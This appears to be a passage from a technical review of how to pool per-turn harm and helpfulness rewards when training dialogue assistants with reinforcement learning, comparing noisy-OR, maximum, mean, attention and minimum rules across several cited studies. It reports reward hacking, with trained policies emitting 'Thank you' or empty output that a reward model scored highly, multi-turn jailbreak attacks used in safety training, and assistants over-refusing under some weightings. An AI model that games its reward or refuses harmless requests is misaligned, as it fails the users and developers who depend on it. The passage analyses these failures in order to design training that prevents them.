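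Under **mean pooling**, each turn's share of the total is −p_t/T, which gets closer to zero as the conversation gets longer. The dangerous turn's share is −0.14 in a five-turn conversation and −0.035 in a twenty-turn one. A developer who needs a reward before the conversation ends can use the change in the running mean instead.

Under **attention pooling**, a turn's contribution is −w_t p_t, and the weight w_t can't be computed until the conversation ends. Training on finished conversations avoids this problem, but the penalty for a turn still depends on what the assistant says afterwards. The developer can also recompute the pooled score after each turn, using only the turns so far.

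The table applies these rules to the running example, using the change in the running score for mean and attention pooling. The attention weights are the same as before, with 0.60 on the last turn.

| Turn | Score | Raw score, −p_t | Noisy-OR | Max | Mean | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Second | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
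| Third (dangerous) | 0.70 | −0.70 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −0.21 | −0.42 |
| Fourth | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.11 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Last | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | +0.04 | +0.21 |
| Total | | −1.00 | −1.52 | −0.70 | −0.20 | −0.19 |

Mean and attention pooling both reward the assistant for harmless turns after the dangerous one. With attention pooling, the reward for the final goodbye offsets half of the penalty for the dangerous advice.

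Max pooling has a different weakness, which is that once a conversation contains a serious violation, the assistant has no incentive to avoid further ones that are no worse. If the assistant adds a sixth turn that also scores 0.70, the reward falls by 1.20 under noisy-OR but doesn't change under max pooling. Similarly, if the reward model wrongly scores the opening turn 0.70, max pooling doesn't penalize any later turn that scores 0.70 or less. For harm, this is a good reason to prefer the noisy-OR reward, perhaps with a cap so that one overconfident score cannot dominate training.

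Under noisy-OR, a bad turn gets its full penalty only if the developer computes the reward in logarithms. If the developer instead takes differences in P itself, each turn's penalty is p_t multiplied by the probability that all earlier turns were good. The sixth turn's penalty would then be 0.15, because P is already high after the first five turns.

These rewards can also depend on information missing from the policy's input. *To the Max* (2024) notes that when the objective is a maximum, the best action depends on the highest reward so far as well as the current situation, so the policy's input must include that reward. Early and colleagues passed the reward model's hidden state to their control agents for a similar reason. A dialogue policy's input includes the whole conversation, which often shows that something has gone wrong, but not the score the reward model gave it. The noisy-OR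 reward doesn't require adding earlier scores to the input, because a turn's penalty doesn't depend on them.

All of this assumes that each score judges only the latest turn. If the score instead estimates whether anything has gone wrong so far, it already reflects earlier mistakes, so summing the scores penalizes the same mistake repeatedly. An error in the third of twenty turns would be penalized eighteen times. The reward should then be the change in the score from one prefix to the next. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) tested rewards of this type in mathematical reasoning, using differences between scores for how useful each partial solution was. Training improved more steadily than with two other kinds of step reward. When those two were the only reward, the policy wrote longer and longer solutions that scored well while its accuracy fell.

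### Replacing the sum with the minimum

The most direct evidence that adding up rewards can ruin training comes from mathematics. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) noticed that developers use process reward models in two incompatible ways. They usually choose among finished solutions by ranking each one by its lowest step reward, but they train a policy on the sum of the step rewards. A solution with one fatal error and many good steps would therefore rank low among finished solutions but could still earn a high reward in training.

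Cheng and colleagues therefore replace the sum of future rewards with their minimum. Let w be the step with the lowest reward in a solution of n steps. The return, which is the quantity that training credits to step t, becomes

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

When the pooling function is the minimum, steps up to and including the worst one share its low value, because they led to it. Later steps get no reward, because they cannot change the minimum.

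They implement this by reweighting the rewards before an ordinary sum:

r*_t = r_t × e^(−r_t/α) / (e^(−r_1/α) + … + e^(−r_n/α))

At a low temperature α, almost all the weight falls on the worst step. The formula is the softmax-weighted sum that Jia and colleagues use for pooling, with the signs reversed so that the lowest reward gets the largest weight. In the running example, with r_t = −p_t and α = 0.1, the setting Cheng and colleagues used, the dangerous turn gets a reward of −0.69 and the others get almost zero. The first three turns then have a return of about −0.69 and the last two about 0.

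The running-maximum reward gives returns of −0.70, −0.65, −0.60, 0 and 0, nearly the same as the reweighting. When two turns are equally bad, the running maximum assigns the whole penalty to the earlier one, while the reweighting splits it equally between them. With either method, the total penalty is no larger than for a single bad turn.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a wrong solution from one of their training runs. Its first three steps set out a plan, and the other six tried to carry it out. An advantage measures how much better an action did than expected, and training makes actions with positive advantages more likely. With summed rewards, the three planning steps had advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, so the policy was learning to plan without solving anything. With the minimum, all nine steps had negative advantages, and the first wrong step received the largest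 penalty.

For the full experiment, they trained a process reward model on human labels of individual steps and used it to train three language models on about 8,000 problems. With summed rewards, training a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to around 30%. The table shows the best checkpoints from the stable runs on the same model.

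| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.5% |
| Correctness of the final answer | 48.3% |
| Step rewards, minimum | 49.3% |
| Step rewards, minimum, plus known answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

The runs with step rewards needed about 30% of the training steps to match the accuracy of the run with final answers alone. The 4-point gain from adding known answers is somewhat uncertain, because nearly all of it came from one small benchmark, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. But combining step rewards with known answers also did best with the other two language models, by 2 to 4 points.

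Using the minimum delayed exploitation of the reward model but did not prevent it. At training step 270, the model trained only on step rewards began to produce irrelevant text such as "Thank you", or nothing at all, and the reward model scored these outputs highly. Reporting the best checkpoint hides this failure. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* later used the same training framework, and in two of its settings exploitation began too early for the researchers to evaluate the models.

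*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, attributes the weakness of summed rewards to compensation, where a few high-reward steps offset wrong ones. Compensation requires rewards that can be positive. The noisy-OR rewards are never above zero, so a good turn cannot offset a bad one even when the rewards are summed. Whether to sum rewards depends on whether the sum is meaningful, so the title *Stop Summation* is too strong as a rule for all rewards.

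### Log-probabilities as rewards

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) tested the noisy-OR reward in mathematics. Its model estimates h_t, the probability that step t is wrong given that all earlier steps were right. This definition keeps the noisy-OR formula exact even when the steps are not independent. The step reward is log(1 − h_t).

They justify it with the reward-shaping theorem that adding the change in some measure of progress to an existing reward does not change which policy is best. In their derivation the existing reward is zero, so the added term is the whole reward. The better justification is that the rewards add up to the log-probability of a correct solution.

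They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on these rewards without showing it any correct answers, and compared it with the method of Cheng and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Log-probability | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| Minerva Math | 40.0% | 30.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 39.3% | 36.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 43.3% | 26.6% |
| AMC 2023 | 67.5% | 70.0% |

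The log-probability reward gave higher accuracy on five of the six benchmarks. The largest gap, on AIME 2024, was five problems out of 30, and accuracy there fell to 33.3% when the researchers added a reward for correct answers, so chance plays a large part in the gap. The two methods also learn different step scores, since one estimates where the first error occurs and the other judges each step. The comparison is therefore good evidence that summing log-probabilities can train a policy stably, but weaker evidence that it works better than taking the minimum.

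Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that matters more for anyone who has only conversation labels. They trained their reward model with the noisy-OR bag loss plus a second loss that used labels for the first wrong step, and varied the number of those labels. They measured how often the model picked a correct solution from a set of candidates.

| First-error labels used | 8 candidates | 128 candidates |
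|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 38.2% |
| 10% | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| 100% | 53.0% | 56.6% |
| Majority vote, for comparison | 46.2% | 44.8% |

Without any step labels, the model did worse as the number of candidates grew, and ended up well below a simple majority vote. More candidates mean more chances to find a wrong solution that the model scores too highly. Training a policy is a much stronger search for such errors than picking from 128 candidates, so a noisy-OR reward learned from whole-conversation labels alone would be risky to optimize. Adding a tenth of the step labels removed about half of the deficit at 128 candidates. For dialogue, this is a reason to label the first bad turn in a small share of the bad conversations.

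### Averages in group-relative training

Many developers train policies with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage based on how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Basic GRPO applies the same advantage to every part of a response. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* adapts GRPO to give each turn its own advantage.

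The policy in that work plays the customer in marketing calls for financial products, and a fixed language model plays the agent. For each customer profile, training samples eight complete dialogues. The reward for a turn is half a score for the whole dialogue, which measures how well the customer stays in character, and half a score for the turn's own coherence, naturalness, relevance and lack of repetition. Each dialogue i is then represented by the mean of its turn rewards:

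R_i = (r_1 + … + r_T) / T

If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of R over the eight dialogues, the advantage of a turn is

A_t = (r_t − μ) / σ

The average of these advantages over a dialogue equals the dialogue's own advantage, (R_i − μ)/σ. The method therefore ranks dialogues by mean pooling but still distinguishes between turns within a dialogue.

In the running example, using 1 − p_t as the turn reward gives 0.95, 0.90, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95, with a mean of 0.80. If the group has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the turn advantages are +1, 0, −12, 0 and +1, which average −2. Training on these separate advantages discourages only the dangerous advice, whereas basic GRPO would give all five turns −2 and discourage the harmless greeting just as strongly.

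The −12 is so extreme because the rule divides differences between turns by the spread between dialogue averages, which vary less than single turns do, especially in long dialogues. The same bad turn will therefore usually get a more extreme advantage in a group of long dialogues than in a group of short ones. A turn's advantage also doesn't account for the rewards of later turns, so an answer that looks fine but leads to trouble three turns later is penalized only through a score for the whole dialogue, if there is one. Cheng and colleagues' minimum does pass penalties back to earlier turns.

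Training raised the average naturalness score from 4.46 to 4.97 out of 5 and the match with the customer profile from 84.3% to 92.6%. It rewarded these same two quantities, measured with the same rubric and profile extractor, so the gains show that the optimization worked but give little evidence that the simulated customers became more lifelike. The model predicted real customers' words about as well as before. The researchers did not compare the mean with any other pooling function, and the trained model imitates a user, not an assistant, so the choice of the mean remains untested for training an assistant.

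### Separate models for harm and helpfulness

An assistant that trains only on harm rewards can earn the highest possible total, zero, by saying nothing. It also needs a reward for being useful, and usefulness follows a different rule from harm. One natural design uses two reward models. The first gives each turn a harm score p_t and the second a helpfulness score q_t, where high is good, and each has its own pooling function:

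R = (q_1 + … + q_T)/T − λ × max(p_1, …, p_T)

The weight λ sets how much harm counts. Harmless turns after a dangerous answer can raise the average helpfulness, but they cannot lower the penalty for that answer. The corresponding reward for turn t is q_t/T minus λ times the rise in the running maximum of harm at that turn. The developer can replace either term, for instance by using noisy-OR for harm or a helpfulness rule that gives credit when a later answer resolves the request.

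Some evidence supports keeping the models separate. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models trained on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on a mixture, and concluded that joint training creates a conflict within the model. The models trained on harmlessness did best overall, except on tasks where a proper answer was better than a refusal. All of these models judged single replies, so the experiment supports separate training but doesn't show which pooling function to use.

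Developers of single-reply systems already separate helpfulness and harm. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) describes two methods that do this. Safe-RLHF trains one model for helpfulness and another for harm, then maximizes the helpfulness score while keeping the harm score under a limit. Reward Soup trains policies with separate reward models, then merges the policies.

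Reinforcement learning can handle an objective that mixes a sum with a maximum. Nägele and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft in changing wind, with an objective equal to the usual sum of rewards minus c times the highest speed reached. Over a range of values for c, these agents consistently got a better trade-off between landing rewards and top speed than agents penalized for speed at every step. Some advantage was to be expected, because the comparison used the measure they were trained on. A reward that matches the objective exactly can still lead to overfitting: when the same researchers applied their method to investing, it improved the ratio of returns to risk from 10.5 to 13.3 in the training years but made no significant difference in later years.

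In dialogue, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, come closest to the two-model design. They trained assistants on conversations with images, in which a simulated attacker works towards a harmful request over several turns. A large language model gives every reply a helpfulness score and a safety score, and the reward is

R = α_1(βq_1 + s_1) + … + α_T(βq_T + s_T)

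where s_t is the safety score, β is the weight on helpfulness, and the turn weights α_t add up to 1. The weights are larger for turns where eight sampled replies differ most in safety, since the assistant's behaviour there is still unsettled. Helpfulness and safety have separate scores but share the same turn weights, so in this respect the system stops short of separate pooling.

Zhu and colleagues compared their weights with equal weights and with a version that emphasizes the least safe turn. GPT-4o judged the win rates below by comparing each trained model's replies with the original model's, so 0.5 means no change.

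| Turn weights | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 48.9% |
| Equal | 0.27 | 0.54 | 29.5% |
| Least safe turn | 0.52 | 0.53 | 10.4% |
| By variation in safety | 0.63 | 0.58 | 28.1% |

Emphasizing the worst turn cut successful attacks to about a third of the level under equal weights. It also made the assistant more helpful, apparently because equal weights led it to refuse too often. The researchers prefer their own weights because they balance helpfulness and safety better, but a developer whose priority is avoiding any harmful turn could reasonably choose the minimum. This is the best evidence from dialogue that pooling over the worst turn changes a trained policy, but it comes from one language model and one benchmark, and the harmlessness win rate barely reflects the drop in attacks.

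#### Choosing the weight

The strongest practical objection to separate models is that someone has to choose λ, and its effect is hard to foresee. Suppose the dangerous answer in the running example has a helpfulness of 0.9, since it gives the user what they asked for, while a refusal would score 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.05 for harm. Compared with refusing, the dangerous answer raises average helpfulness by 0.12 and maximum harm by 0.60, so refusing earns a higher reward only if λ is above 0.2. In a twenty-turn conversation with otherwise similar turns, the answer raises average helpfulness by 0.03, and the threshold falls to 0.05. If λ were fixed between 0.05 and 0.2, the assistant would learn to give the dangerous answer in short conversations and refuse in long ones. Adding up the helpfulness scores instead of averaging them would put the threshold at 1 for both lengths, but would also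 reward the assistant for making conversations longer.

Experiments by Zhu and colleagues show that the effect of the weight on helpfulness, β, can be hard to predict. With β at 0, 0.1, 1 and 10, the helpfulness win rate was 0.21, 0.63, 0.27 and 0.26, so raising β from 0.1 to 1 made the assistant far less helpful. They suggest that too much weight disrupts the habit, learned in an earlier stage of training, of refusing first and then explaining. Chance differences between training runs may also have contributed. A developer therefore has to try several weights and inspect the results.

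A limit on harm, as in Safe-RLHF, is easier to interpret than a weight. The developer might require that the highest harm score in each conversation average no more than 0.02 across conversations, and let training adjust λ until the policy meets the limit. The developer still has to choose the limit, which is meaningful only if the harm scores are well calibrated.

#### One label for two models

An overall rating can't show which of the two models was wrong. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the models predict an average helpfulness of 0.80 and a maximum harm of 0.10, which gives R = 0.75. The user's rating, converted to the same scale, is 0.45. Raising the highest harm score to 0.70 would match that rating, and so would lowering the average helpfulness to 0.50. Training on the rating alone does some of each, raising one turn's harm score and lowering the helpfulness scores of all five turns, even if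 the user only found the answers too long. A policy trained on these scores could start refusing harmless requests because a user disliked long answers to similar ones.

Asking raters about helpfulness and harm separately solves most of this. PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset used in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, has separate human preferences for the two, and conversation ratings could be split the same way. A developer who already has many single ratings could instead train the harm model on a smaller set of conversations that reviewers have checked for violations, keep it fixed, and fit only the helpfulness model to the ratings. Any harm that the harm model misses will then lower the helpfulness scores of the turns around it.
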